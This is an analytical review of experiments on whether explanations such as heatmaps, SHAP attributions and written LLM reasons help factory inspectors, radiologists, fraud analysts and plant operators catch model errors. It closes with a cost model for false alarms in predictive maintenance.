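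Hindsight makes explanations look more useful than they would be at work. The mall engineers received the name of the fault along with the chart, and a drop in pressure looks obvious to anyone who already knows that a pressure sensor has failed. Jutte and Odyurt's SHAP values also depended on knowing the true condition. The readers in all these cases were engineers or developers with time to think, not operators who had to decide on the spot.

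No study included a second group of engineers who examined the same errors without the explanations. In several cases a simpler tool might have been enough, such as a range check for the pressure sensor or a plot of the truck's signals. The reports show that an explanation can lead an engineer to the source of an error, but they can't show how often this happens or how much the explanation adds to what engineers could learn from the sensor readings alone.

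## Experiments in which professionals could overrule the model

A few experiments with professionals include a comparison group that sees the prediction without its explanation, which the case reports lack. Only one took place in a factory. The others tested radiologists and fraud analysts, and their results may not apply to machine operators.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

Senoner and colleagues ran the factory experiment with a whole shift of 56 workers at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. They excluded six workers who ran out of time and two who approved every board. The remaining 48 had an average of 13.8 years of experience.

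Each worker approved or rejected the same 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect, such as a missing component or one mounted the wrong way round. Every worker saw a reference picture of a defect-free board and a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the algorithm could make mistakes, but not how often it did. They randomly chose which workers would also see a heatmap. The final sample included 26 workers who saw heatmaps and 22 who did not.

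The algorithm had learned from 50 images of defect-free boards of each type. It scored a new image by its similarity to them, and the heatmap coloured the regions that differed most. This is close to a contribution plot, which also shows where readings depart from normal, and differs from a SHAP attribution. A bright spot therefore showed the worker which component to compare with the reference picture.

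Workers with heatmaps reached a balanced accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 88.6% for workers who had only the score. They overruled 96.9% of the wrong predictions, while the other group overruled 86.4%. Both groups took about five seconds per image. The algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, so workers with only the score did worse than the algorithm alone. Of the 26 workers with heatmaps, 19 did better than the algorithm.

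### What five errors can show

The algorithm was wrong on only five of the 200 images. It missed two of the 28 defective boards and wrongly rejected three of the 172 sound ones. These counts follow from its 92.9% detection rate for defective boards and its balanced accuracy of 95.6%, which implies that it passed 98.3% of the sound boards. The supplement by Senoner and colleagues confirms the counts.

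The 22 workers who saw only the score made 110 judgements about wrong predictions and accepted the prediction in 15 of them. The 26 workers who saw heatmaps did so in 4 of 130. A single misleading board could explain most of the difference. If half of the workers without heatmaps had accepted the wrong prediction for the same board, it would account for 11 of the 15.

The difference is statistically significant (one-sided P = 0.007), but the test treats the workers as the sample. The result suggests that other workers would respond similarly to these five images, but it provides little evidence of how anyone would respond to other errors. Senoner and colleagues also don't report false rejections and missed defects separately, so the heatmaps may have helped with only one of the two.

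The gain in overall accuracy is more reliable because it is based on all 200 images, but very little of it comes from images that the algorithm got wrong. The published rates imply that workers who saw only the score made about 13 errors each on average, and workers who also saw a heatmap made about three. Of the roughly ten errors per worker that the heatmap prevented, only about 0.5 involved a wrong prediction. In the rest, the worker would have overruled a correct one. For example, workers with only the score rejected about eight defect-free boards each, while those with a heatmap rejected fewer than one. The algorithm had also already flagged at least three quarters of the extra defects that the heatmap group found.

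So the heatmap mainly helped workers agree with an algorithm that was nearly always right. This is useful on a production line, but it is different from helping them catch errors. The errors were also fairly easy to catch, since workers without heatmaps overruled 86% of them. Errors that look convincing to an experienced inspector would be a harder test.

Most of the alarms in the experiment were true, which is also unusual. Of the 29 boards that the algorithm flagged, 26 (90%) were defective, compared with below 1% and about 4% of flagged items on the two production lines described earlier. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that defects were more common than in normal work, but argue that this hardly matters because both groups saw the same images. That makes the comparison fair, but the experiment doesn't show how inspectors would treat a heatmap after thirty false alarms in a row.

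The published paper lists a company, EthonAI, as one author's present address, and Siemens funded another author's work. The team preregistered its hypotheses and assigned workers at random, which limits how far any commercial interest could have shaped the result. A replication by an unconnected group, with more model errors, would still be useful.

### Radiologists and lung lesions

Senoner and colleagues repeated the design in 2024 with 113 radiologists in the United States, who judged 50 chest X-rays online. Seven of the X-rays showed at least one lung lesion. All the radiologists saw a neural network's score, and 52 of them also saw a heatmap made with Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions most responsible for the score. The network again made five errors (three false alarms and two missed lesions).

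| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 26 | 61 | 52 |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

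The heatmaps improved the radiologists' balanced accuracy. Radiologists with heatmaps agreed with the network more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Because 45 of the 50 predictions were right, the extra agreement prevented about 4.4 errors per radiologist and caused only about 0.35. Overall accuracy can therefore improve while overreliance gets worse.

The paper doesn't test whether the drop from 57.7% to 50.8% is statistically significant. A rough test that treats every judgement as independent gives a two-sided P of about 0.10, so the drop may be due to chance. The result does rule out a gain as large as the one in the factory, at least for these five X-rays.

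Explanations could mislead operators more often where most alarms are false. In the pump example, operators receive 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. If explanations raised their agreement with alarms as much as in the radiology experiment, by 9.7 percentage points for correct alarms and 6.9 for wrong ones, operators would act on about 9 more true alarms and 34 more false ones. This is only an illustration, because the radiology rates cover all predictions, including those of no lesion.

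Radiologists accepted a larger share of the network's false alarms than of its misses, as can be worked out from the published figures. In both groups, the average radiologist overlooked 0.67 of the seven lesions, and so accepted at most 0.67 of the network's two misses, or about a third. The average radiologist accepted 2.1 of the network's five wrong predictions without a heatmap and 2.5 with one, so at least 1.4 and 1.8 of these, respectively, were false alarms. That is at least 48% of the three false alarms without heatmaps and at least 60% with them.

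This fits what Senoner and colleagues say about the radiologists' caution. Missing a lesion has far worse consequences than ordering an unnecessary scan, so a radiologist has good reason to accept a doubtful alarm and to search an X-ray that the network has cleared. Plant operators may be similarly cautious when an outage costs much more than an inspection. The bounds are too loose to show which kind of error the heatmaps made radiologists more likely to accept.

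### Can people check the marked spot?

The results may differ because factory workers could compare a highlighted part, such as a capacitor, with the same part in a reference picture. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient without a lesion. Lung lesions are often small and easy to overlook, and someone who examines a highlighted shadow may still be unsure what it is. The highlight may then make them more likely to call it a lesion.

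Some evidence supports this. Without heatmaps, factory workers overruled 86% of wrong predictions and radiologists 58%, so the right answer seems to have been easier to verify in the factory. Senoner and colleagues also gave the circuit-board task to untrained people recruited online, and heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the workers' 7.7. Training should matter little if using the heatmap only means comparing two pictures.

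But the experiments differed in other ways. The factory heatmap showed deviations from a sound product, whereas Grad-CAM showed what had influenced a network. The factory algorithm was much more accurate, and its users worked on site instead of online. Each experiment included only five errors, so the particular images could also explain the difference. A direct test would repeat the factory experiment and hide the reference picture from half of the workers. If being able to check by eye explains the difference, heatmaps should help those workers much less with wrong predictions.

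The same reasoning suggests that heatmaps should help more with false alarms than with misses. When a defect-free board triggers an alarm, the heatmap highlights the supposed defect, so a worker can inspect that spot and see whether the defect is real. When the algorithm misses a defect, the heatmap may highlight nothing, or something harmless. Checking a harmless spot won't reveal a defect elsewhere on the board, and the heatmap might lead the worker to search less carefully. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2024) used simulated inspections to study how such effects depend on whether the prediction and the highlight are accurate.

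The heatmaps in Zug could help with misses at all only because the workers inspected every board, including those that the algorithm had passed.

### Fraud analysts with tables instead of pictures

Most industrial alarms come from sensor readings, where an attribution is a list of variables rather than a marked spot on an image. The two closest experiments with professionals are about online payments. In both, analysts saw only orders that a fraud model had scored close to its threshold. They had no firm prediction to overrule, so the error rates below are for the analysts' decisions, not the model's.

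In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested three professional analysts who reviewed orders for an online retailer. The analysts first judged 200 orders from the data alone, then 200 with the model's score, and then 300 each with explanations from SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter (an attribution method for models built from decision trees). Each explanation listed the six features with the largest attributions, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away.

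| Information shown | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders declined | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 60 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 45 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 46 |

The analysts were most accurate with the data alone. Half of the orders in the sample were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, and the analysts did barely better than that with the score. Explanations recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the gain was not statistically significant. The drop in accuracy with the score was significant only at the 10% level, which the team had chosen as its threshold.

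When they saw explanations, the analysts declined fewer legitimate orders but missed more fraud than when they saw the data alone. A company that loses more from fraud than from turning away customers might have been better off showing neither the score nor the explanation. However, all three analysts went through the stages in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

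The analysts rated TreeInterpreter most favourably, although they were slightly less accurate with it than with the other two methods. They liked LIME least, perhaps because its explanations varied so little. One feature appeared in 90% of them, so it gave analysts little help in telling one alert from another.

### A more realistic repeat

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat of the experiment with the same three analysts and new orders. Four of the 2021 researchers took part. The repeat was closer to the analysts' normal work because it used the real fraud rate among reviewed orders, 15%, and let analysts escalate a suspicious order to a senior colleague. The sample was also larger, with 500 orders for each kind of information.

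The repeat experiment added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed features chosen at random, and the other listed irrelevant features, such as the seconds in an order's timestamp or the last two digits of an IP address. If real explanations help because of their content, analysts should do better with them than with the fake ones.

The team also measured errors in money. With the values they chose, the measure is

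$$\text{revenue lost}=\frac{0.8\times\text{legitimate orders declined}+3\times\text{frauds approved}}{4\times\text{all legitimate orders}}$$

where each quantity is the total value of the orders in dollars. A legitimate order counts four times its value because the customer is expected to spend three times as much again later. Declining it costs 0.8 times its value, from a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later business. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value, including refunds, fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

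| Information shown | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders declined | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 66 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 58 |
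| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62 |

Neither the score nor the explanations significantly reduced the revenue lost. The score made the analysts about 6 percentage points more accurate and 28 seconds faster, but the accuracy gain was worth little because it came from declining fewer legitimate orders. The analysts missed about as much fraud as before, and missed fraud costs more than declining a legitimate order. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, since approving every order would have been about 85% accurate.

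Most of the time saved came from fewer escalations, each counted as 600 extra seconds. Escalations fell from 5.9% of orders to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

Analysts were about 16 seconds slower with SHAP than with the score alone, and 14 seconds slower with TreeInterpreter, which offset some of the time saved. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no significant change in error rates or escalations to make up for the delay. The analysts also did about as well with random features as with real attributions, so the content of the explanations made no measurable difference.

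The share of fraud caught fell from 49% with the score to around 40% with real explanations. A similar drop for machine faults would worry a plant manager. But there were only about 75 frauds for each kind of information, so the difference is about seven or eight cases and could be due to chance. The drop was the same with random features. If the drop is real, the cause may be that any explanation was shown at all, or that the explanations came last.

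The explanations did affect the analysts' confidence. In the 2023 preprint of the study, Amarasinghe and colleagues report that analysts felt sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were statistically significant. LIME, which produced the most confidence, also had the highest loss of revenue, although that difference was not significant. Confidence was lower with the fake explanations, so the analysts evidently noticed something wrong with them, but they didn't make better decisions when the explanations were real.

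The score lowered accuracy in the 2021 experiment and raised it in the repeat. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who are used to little fraud may do badly when half the orders are fraudulent. The 2021 figures fit this, because the analysts never declined more than about a quarter of the orders. The results for explanations were mostly similar across the two experiments. Explanations did not make decisions significantly more accurate than the score alone in either one.

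These results are compatible with the idea that explanations help when people can check them. An attribution might point to a delivery address far from the billing address, but the analyst could already see both addresses, and they don't show whether the customer was sending a present. Finding out would mean contacting the customer. Analysts escalated orders for that purpose, and explanations did not significantly change how often they escalated. The results also fit a simpler account, in which experienced analysts already know which features matter and learn nothing from a list of them.

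A pump operator at a screen is in a similar position to the fraud analysts, but may be able to go and check the sensor. None of these experiments tested whether this matters, but an attribution that directs the operator to the right sensor could be more useful than attributions were to the analysts, who had to decide from the screen or pass the order on.

In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for explanations that showed how the highlighted features had related to past decisions. They also wanted the software to use the attributions to put the relevant data first on the screen.

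### Security analysts and false alerts

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, asked 24 participants to decide whether computer-security alerts were real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. This is close to an operator's task because it involves rejecting false alarms. Only 12 of the participants were security analysts, and the rest were graduate students with a background in the subject. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation.

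| Explanation | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Mental workload (0–100) | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence with optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

The counterfactual display stated what would have lowered the alert's priority, and some versions had sliders for trying out other values. Participants could use it to test the system's reasoning, and they were significantly more accurate with it than with the confidence display or the written reason alone. But they did at least as well when they saw a confidence bar and could open a written reason, which offers no such test, so the result doesn't clearly show that people benefit from explanations they can check.

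This experiment cannot show whether any of the displays was better than no explanation, because every participant always had an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an experiment with five anaesthetists for a related flaw. It compared a model with SHAP explanations against the doctors' unaided judgement, so the improvement could have come entirely from the model's predictions.

Rajhans does not report how often the system's recommendations were wrong, or separate false positives from missed threats. The count of changed decisions includes any change made after reading the explanation, so a higher count isn't necessarily better. None of the four displays was a feature attribution, although Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, recommends offering attributions to senior analysts as a more detailed view. Each display received only 96 judgements, and Rajhans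 presents the design advice as preliminary.

### What a test with plant operators would need

A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which plant operators or maintenance staff judged predictions shown with explanations and the results separated false positives from false negatives. The Siemens experiment remains the closest, but it reports both types of error together.

It is hard to tell whether an explanation changed anyone's mind. The Siemens workers answered only once, after seeing the score, so some of those who accepted a wrong prediction may have made the same mistake on their own. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of alerts about attacks on drones, records each operator's decision before and after the explanation appears. This makes it possible to measure how often operators who were right at first keep their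 answer when the system is wrong. A factory experiment could calculate this rate separately for false alarms and misses.

Getting enough errors is harder, because a good classifier makes few of them. At the Siemens algorithm's error rate, a worker would have to judge 2,000 images to see 50 wrong predictions, which would take nearly six hours at the pace the experiment allowed. Researchers could add errors to a shorter test, but the classifier would then seem less reliable than it is, and workers might trust it less. The 2021 fraud experiment may have had a similar problem because it raised the share of fraud to half.

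Giving each worker a different set of images would avoid both problems. If 48 workers each saw five different errors among 200 images, the experiment would cover 240 errors, and nobody would see an unusual number of them. The researchers could also choose how many of the 240 were false alarms and how many misses. To find out whether the attribution itself helps, they would need to show one group the score with a plain list of abnormal readings and another group the score with the attribution.

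## Experiments on trust in plausible explanations

The fraud analysts in the repeat experiment felt sure of more of their decisions when they saw LIME's explanations, but their decisions were no better. A plant manager might worry that explanations would affect operators the same way. For example, an operator who receives an alarm might see vibration at the top of the chart and find the explanation plausible, knowing that worn bearings vibrate. The operator might then conclude that the system is competent and order a new bearing without checking whether the accelerometer is loose.

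Each step of this account needs its own evidence:

| Step | What would show that it happens |
|---|---|
| The operator recognises a familiar story | Operators find the explanations of false alarms as convincing as those of true alarms |
| The operator takes the story as a sign of competence | Operators report more trust when the alarm comes with an explanation |
| The operator checks less | Operators ask fewer questions, or look at the raw readings less often |
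| The operator accepts a wrong prediction | Operators accept more false alarms with an explanation than without one |

Operators can trust a classifier without over-relying on it. In *Beyond Explainable AI*, a position paper, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) define trust as psychological confidence in a system and reliance as practical dependence on it. A questionnaire can measure trust, but measuring reliance requires watching what people do. An operator may trust the classifier and still inspect every pump because site rules require it.

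Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured both. Their participants answered 30 questions each, either science questions for laypeople or diagnoses for doctors. They gave an answer, saw the recommendation of a simulated AI, and could then change their minds. The two measures of reliance use only the cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed:

$$\text{over-reliance}=\frac{\text{switches to the AI's wrong answer}}{\text{disagreements in which the AI was wrong}}$$

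$$\text{under-reliance}=\frac{\text{refusals to switch to the AI's right answer}}{\text{disagreements in which the AI was right}}$$

Asking participants for their own answer before they see the AI's lets researchers exclude those who would have made the same mistake without it, which was not possible in the Siemens experiment. It also makes the task less like an operator's, since an operator rarely has an opinion about a pump before the alarm goes off.

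After each question, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. These ratings predicted behaviour on the next question. Doctors accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Across the three groups of participants, the correlation between trust and switching was 0.80 to 0.95. But Srinivasan and Thomason calculated it from averages for each trust rating, so it overstates how well a rating predicts a single decision. People who doubt their own knowledge may both trust the AI more and switch more often. Reported trust is therefore useful evidence about reliance but can't replace measuring it directly.

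### Adding text to attribution charts

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested whether a written explanation makes such charts more convincing. They recruited 128 people online and showed them seven charts of the kinds developers use to explain models, including SHAP and LIME charts and a circuit-board heatmap from the Siemens study, which Feuerriegel co-authored. Everyone saw each chart once alone and once with a language model's explanation of it.

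On five-point scales, the text raised people's sense that they understood the model from 3.61 to 3.96 and their trust in its prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Once the analysis controlled for the change in perceived understanding, almost none of the gain in trust remained. This fits the account in which a plausible explanation leads to trust. The experiment did not test comprehension, and Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have improved people's understanding or only given them the illusion of it.

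The study by Truss and colleagues did not test overreliance either. They do not describe any of the seven scenarios as showing a wrong prediction, and three of the charts explained a model's overall behaviour instead of a single prediction. Participants made no decisions whose accuracy could be measured.

The result for trust is also less certain than the result for understanding. People who see the same chart with and without extra text may guess which version they are supposed to prefer. In the first half of the experiment, when each person had seen only one version, perceived understanding was still 0.35 points higher with the text, but trust was only 0.10 points higher, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). Truss and colleagues reply that this comparison discards half the data, and its margin of error does include the full gain of 0.26.

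The wording of the text may also have contributed to the gain in trust. The researchers had instructed the language model to end each text by explaining how the chart helps real users. The text for the circuit board included the rise in inspectors' balanced accuracy at Siemens, which is no evidence that this board was defective. When the team left out the two scenarios with such favourable figures, the gain in trust fell only to 0.21, but this doesn't rule out an effect of the wording, because the other texts followed the same instructions.

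### Explanations of wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A language model had supplied an answer to each question, and half of the answers were wrong. The researchers randomly varied whether an answer came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. The explanations were short arguments for the answer, not feature attributions.

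The table shows the results for answers without links:

| | Correct answer alone | Correct answer with explanation | Wrong answer alone | Wrong answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who agreed | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 65.3% | 27.6% |
| Rating of the justification (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
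| Minutes spent | 1.05 | 1.08 | 0.89 | 1.05 |

Explanations increased agreement with both correct and wrong answers. The increase for wrong answers is small in the table, but it was larger when the answers also had links, where agreement rose from 68.2% to 76.9%. Participants rated the arguments for wrong answers as highly as those for correct ones, so for these questions they could not judge whether an answer was right by how convincing its explanation seemed.

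The drop in follow-up questions is the closest evidence that people check less, but participants may also have asked fewer questions because they had already read the reasons for the answer. They did not spend less time on answers with explanations, though they might have if they had stopped thinking.

Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer. The wrong answers were more believable than the correct ones even without an explanation. An experienced operator knows much more about pumps than these participants knew about the questions, and may be better at spotting a bad argument.

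Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, the language model answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half. Participants still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not. The contradictions came from only three questions, and the researchers had not planted them, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

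An attribution chart can contain a similar contradiction. If vibration accounts for most of an alarm while the vibration reading is within its usual range, something is probably wrong with the model or the explanation. The operator can notice this only if the screen shows the reading next to the attribution. The loose accelerometer would not produce this contradiction, because its reading really is high.

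### Misleading explanations of correct advice

An incorrect explanation can do harm even when the prediction is right. Truss and colleagues cite *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, a 2024 study by Morrison and colleagues in which correct advice came with incorrect explanations. People inferred faulty reasoning from the explanations, and that reasoning persisted after they stopped working with the AI.

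The same could happen to an engineer at the Estonian shopping mall, where the explanation of a faulty pressure sensor gave most of the weight to the slow fan. After seeing several such charts, the engineer might conclude that a slow fan is the main sign of this fault, and then suspect the pressure sensor whenever the building's schedule slows the fan.

The usual measures of overreliance would not detect this harm, because they count accepting a correct prediction as a success. An experiment would have to test people again later, without the classifier, to find out what they had learned from the explanations. This matters most for new operators, who have less experience to weigh against a misleading chart.

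### Written advice in industry

*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European EXPLAIN project (2022–2025), lists among its key findings that operators often do not distinguish between a model and the explanation of its output. It recommends evaluating the model's performance separately from the quality of its explanations.

If operators see the classifier and its explanations as one system, they could think better of a poor classifier because its explanations are clear, or worse of a good one because its explanations are confusing. Written advice may make the two harder to tell apart, since the prediction, the reasons and the recommendation appear in the same few sentences.

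*LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes advice about cutting tools. A classifier uses vibration signals to grade a tool's wear as incipient, normal or severe. As a simple form of attribution, the software then replaces each input in turn with its average value and records how much the score for the predicted grade changes. A language model uses the prediction, the five most influential inputs and their recent trends to write a report with a recommended action.

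The design prevents some errors. The language model cannot change the recommended action, which follows fixed rules. The software asks for a human review if the classifier's confidence is below 85% or if a second classifier disagrees. Otherwise, it recommends replacing a severely worn tool and continuing to use any other tool. Operators can see from a review request when to check, which an attribution does not show them. However, the team has not yet calibrated the 85% threshold.

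The researchers also checked the reports' accuracy, but against the system's own data, not the measured wear. If both classifiers confidently grade a worn-out tool as normal, the system will recommend continuing and give five reasons. The report will pass the accuracy check because it describes the wrong prediction faithfully, even though it would give the operator a reassuring explanation of a false negative.

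Experienced machining engineers rated the language model's reports higher than two kinds of report made from fixed templates. The better template achieved most of the same improvement, so the engineers seem to have valued the organised evidence more than the fluent writing. They also rated how confident each report made them in their decision, but high confidence is desirable only if the prediction is right, and their ratings cannot establish that.

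### Disregard after false alarms

Operators can also trust a system too little. People who have received many false alarms tend to respond more slowly to later alarms or ignore them, which automation researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In the pump example, where 85% of alarms are false, operators would have good reason to react this way, but some of the alarms they ignored would be true.

The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment behaved similarly. When their trust in the AI was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% otherwise. This supports only part of the cry-wolf account. The doctors' trust could change as they saw the AI make mistakes, but some may have distrusted it from the start, and it suggested diagnoses instead of raising alarms.

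Srinivasan and Thomason tested an AI that gave reasons for its recommendation only when a participant's trust was below 5 out of 10. At those moments, under-reliance was 13% to 31% lower than among participants who never saw explanations, and final accuracy was 10% to 19% higher. Participants also had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer, so the pause may have contributed.

The same remedy could backfire in a factory. The simulated AI was right 64% or 71% of the time, depending on the version, so people who distrusted it were often mistaken. Operators who distrust the pump alarms are usually right, so reducing false alarms would be a better remedy than persuading operators to accept more alarms.

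Attributions might also make the distrust more selective. If most false alarms come from loose accelerometers, operators may learn to ignore alarms whose attributions rank vibration first but still respond to the rest. That would be better than ignoring every alarm, but worn bearings produce the same ranking, so operators could also ignore real faults. None of these experiments tested whether people learn this.

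### Counter-explanations and pauses

A counter-explanation gives reasons why a prediction may be wrong. In another of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, the AI added one or two such reasons when a participant's trust was above 8 out of 10. For example, it might recommend a diagnosis of bronchitis but mention another possible illness. When trust was this high, over-reliance was 10% to 23% lower than without counter-explanations, and final accuracy was 8% to 20% higher.

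These figures probably overstate the benefit because they compare only moments of high trust, and the counter-explanations may have changed who reached high trust and when. The improvements were smaller across all disagreements between people and the AI. Showing counter-explanations every time helped less. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none, perhaps because they had stopped reading them.

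Choosing the right moments would also be hard in a plant. The participants learned the right answer immediately and rated their trust after every question. An operator may wait weeks to learn whether a pump was failing, and would soon tire of rating the software. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead of ratings, but their estimates were not accurate.

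A simpler method, making people with high trust wait 10 seconds after they saw the recommendation, also reduced their inappropriate reliance on it, at least for the science questions. Telling people with low trust that the AI was "thinking" did not help. The pause would delay an operator only briefly, though over time people may learn to wait without thinking.

A useful counter-explanation for an alarm needs information that the attribution lacks. In the pump example, listing motor current and flow, the two inputs that count slightly against a fault, would hardly make anyone suspect the accelerometer. It would be better to tell operators that a loose accelerometer produces the same readings, and when somebody last checked it. Engineers could write such a message for each sensor in advance.

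### Links, confidence displays and counterfactuals

Of the remedies in Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources helped most clearly. When answers had no explanation, links lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 73.4%. When answers had an explanation, links lowered agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, but language models often give links that are fake or inaccurate.

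However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the answer was wrong, people who opened one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not, although those who clicked may simply have been more careful. In a factory, the equivalent would be a link from the dominant feature to the sensor's recent readings and maintenance record. Showing the readings and the record on the first screen might work better, since operators would not have to click.

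*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested a display of the AI's confidence with 18 people planning meals for diabetes. Accuracy improved significantly (p = 0.004), while average reported trust hardly changed, from 5.2 to 5.0, so people can evidently make better decisions without trusting the system more. But participants answered each question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with its confidence displayed, so some of the improvement may have come from the suggestion or from reconsidering the question.

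Showing the AI's confidence does not by itself stop people from accepting wrong recommendations. Every participant in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments saw the AI's confidence, and the confidence shown to doctors was calibrated, so recommendations with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. Doctors with high trust still accepted a quarter of the AI's wrong diagnoses. For the pump alarm, a calibrated confidence figure would at least show operators that most such alarms are false, which a bar chart of attributions does not.

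An interval-based counterfactual gives a range of readings for which the prediction would have been different. For example, the software might report that it would not have raised the alarm if vibration had been between 2 and 4 mm/s. An operator could then check the vibration with a handheld instrument, and a reading of 3 mm/s would suggest that the accelerometer was at fault.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested interval-based counterfactuals with 236 people who estimated house prices with an AI's help. Participants who saw intervals made significantly smaller errors than those who saw no explanation, and they let the AI decide more often. This was sensible because people generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves. But the reported results do not separate good AI estimates from bad ones, so they don't show whether intervals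 reduce overreliance. When the researchers hid 3 of the 10 facts about each house, the intervals no longer affected how often people relied on the AI.

Another group in the same experiment saw feature importance scores, the closest equivalent to an attribution chart. They were not significantly more accurate than people without explanations, or more likely to rely on the AI. This is some evidence that a list of influential variables is not enough to make people trust the AI, although estimating house prices is very different from judging an alarm.

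### When explanations lower trust

Some researchers expect explanations to protect people from a model's errors by showing when its reasons are bad. Truss and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations reduced trust because they showed that a model was uncertain or relied on accidental patterns. An operator who saw that a gearbox alarm was based mainly on outdoor temperature would have good reason to doubt the alarm.

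The best evidence for this view comes from Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations visibly contradicted themselves. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, about 20% of participants reported less trust with the added text than without it, but the study does not show whether they had noticed a flaw. The experiments with professionals had mixed results, since heatmaps helped the Siemens workers overrule wrong predictions but did not help the radiologists.

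Lower trust is not always an improvement. In one of Srinivasan and Thomason's tests with science questions, people with low trust rejected more correct answers when the AI always explained itself than when it never did. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that these people had seen too many misleading explanations. A bad explanation could likewise lead an operator to dismiss a correct alarm.

Both views can be right about different errors. When a model has learned an accidental pattern, the dominant feature may look out of place, and the operator has a fair chance of noticing this on the chart. But when a faulty sensor produces readings that resemble a real fault, the chart may make the false alarm more convincing, because the dominant feature is the one the operator would expect. A plant could find out which kind of error is more common by mixing charts from past false alarms with charts from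 true alarms and asking its operators which alarms they would doubt.

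## Cost models of explained false alarms

An explanation can save money by shortening the work on a false alarm, but it can also lose money by leading an operator to dismiss a true one. In *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance*, Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball (2025) propose a model for valuing explanations from explainable AI (XAI). The model includes the savings but not the losses from wrongly dismissed alarms, though a small extension can add them.

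### When alarms pay for themselves

Let *f* be the cost of an unexpected failure, *m* the cost of the maintenance that prevents it, TP the number of true alarms and FP the number of false alarms. If the plant carries out full maintenance after every alarm, each true alarm saves *f* − *m* and each false alarm wastes *m*. The alarms save money overall if TP(*f* − *m*) is greater than FP·*m*, or equivalently if *m*/*f* is below the classifier's precision, TP/(TP + FP).

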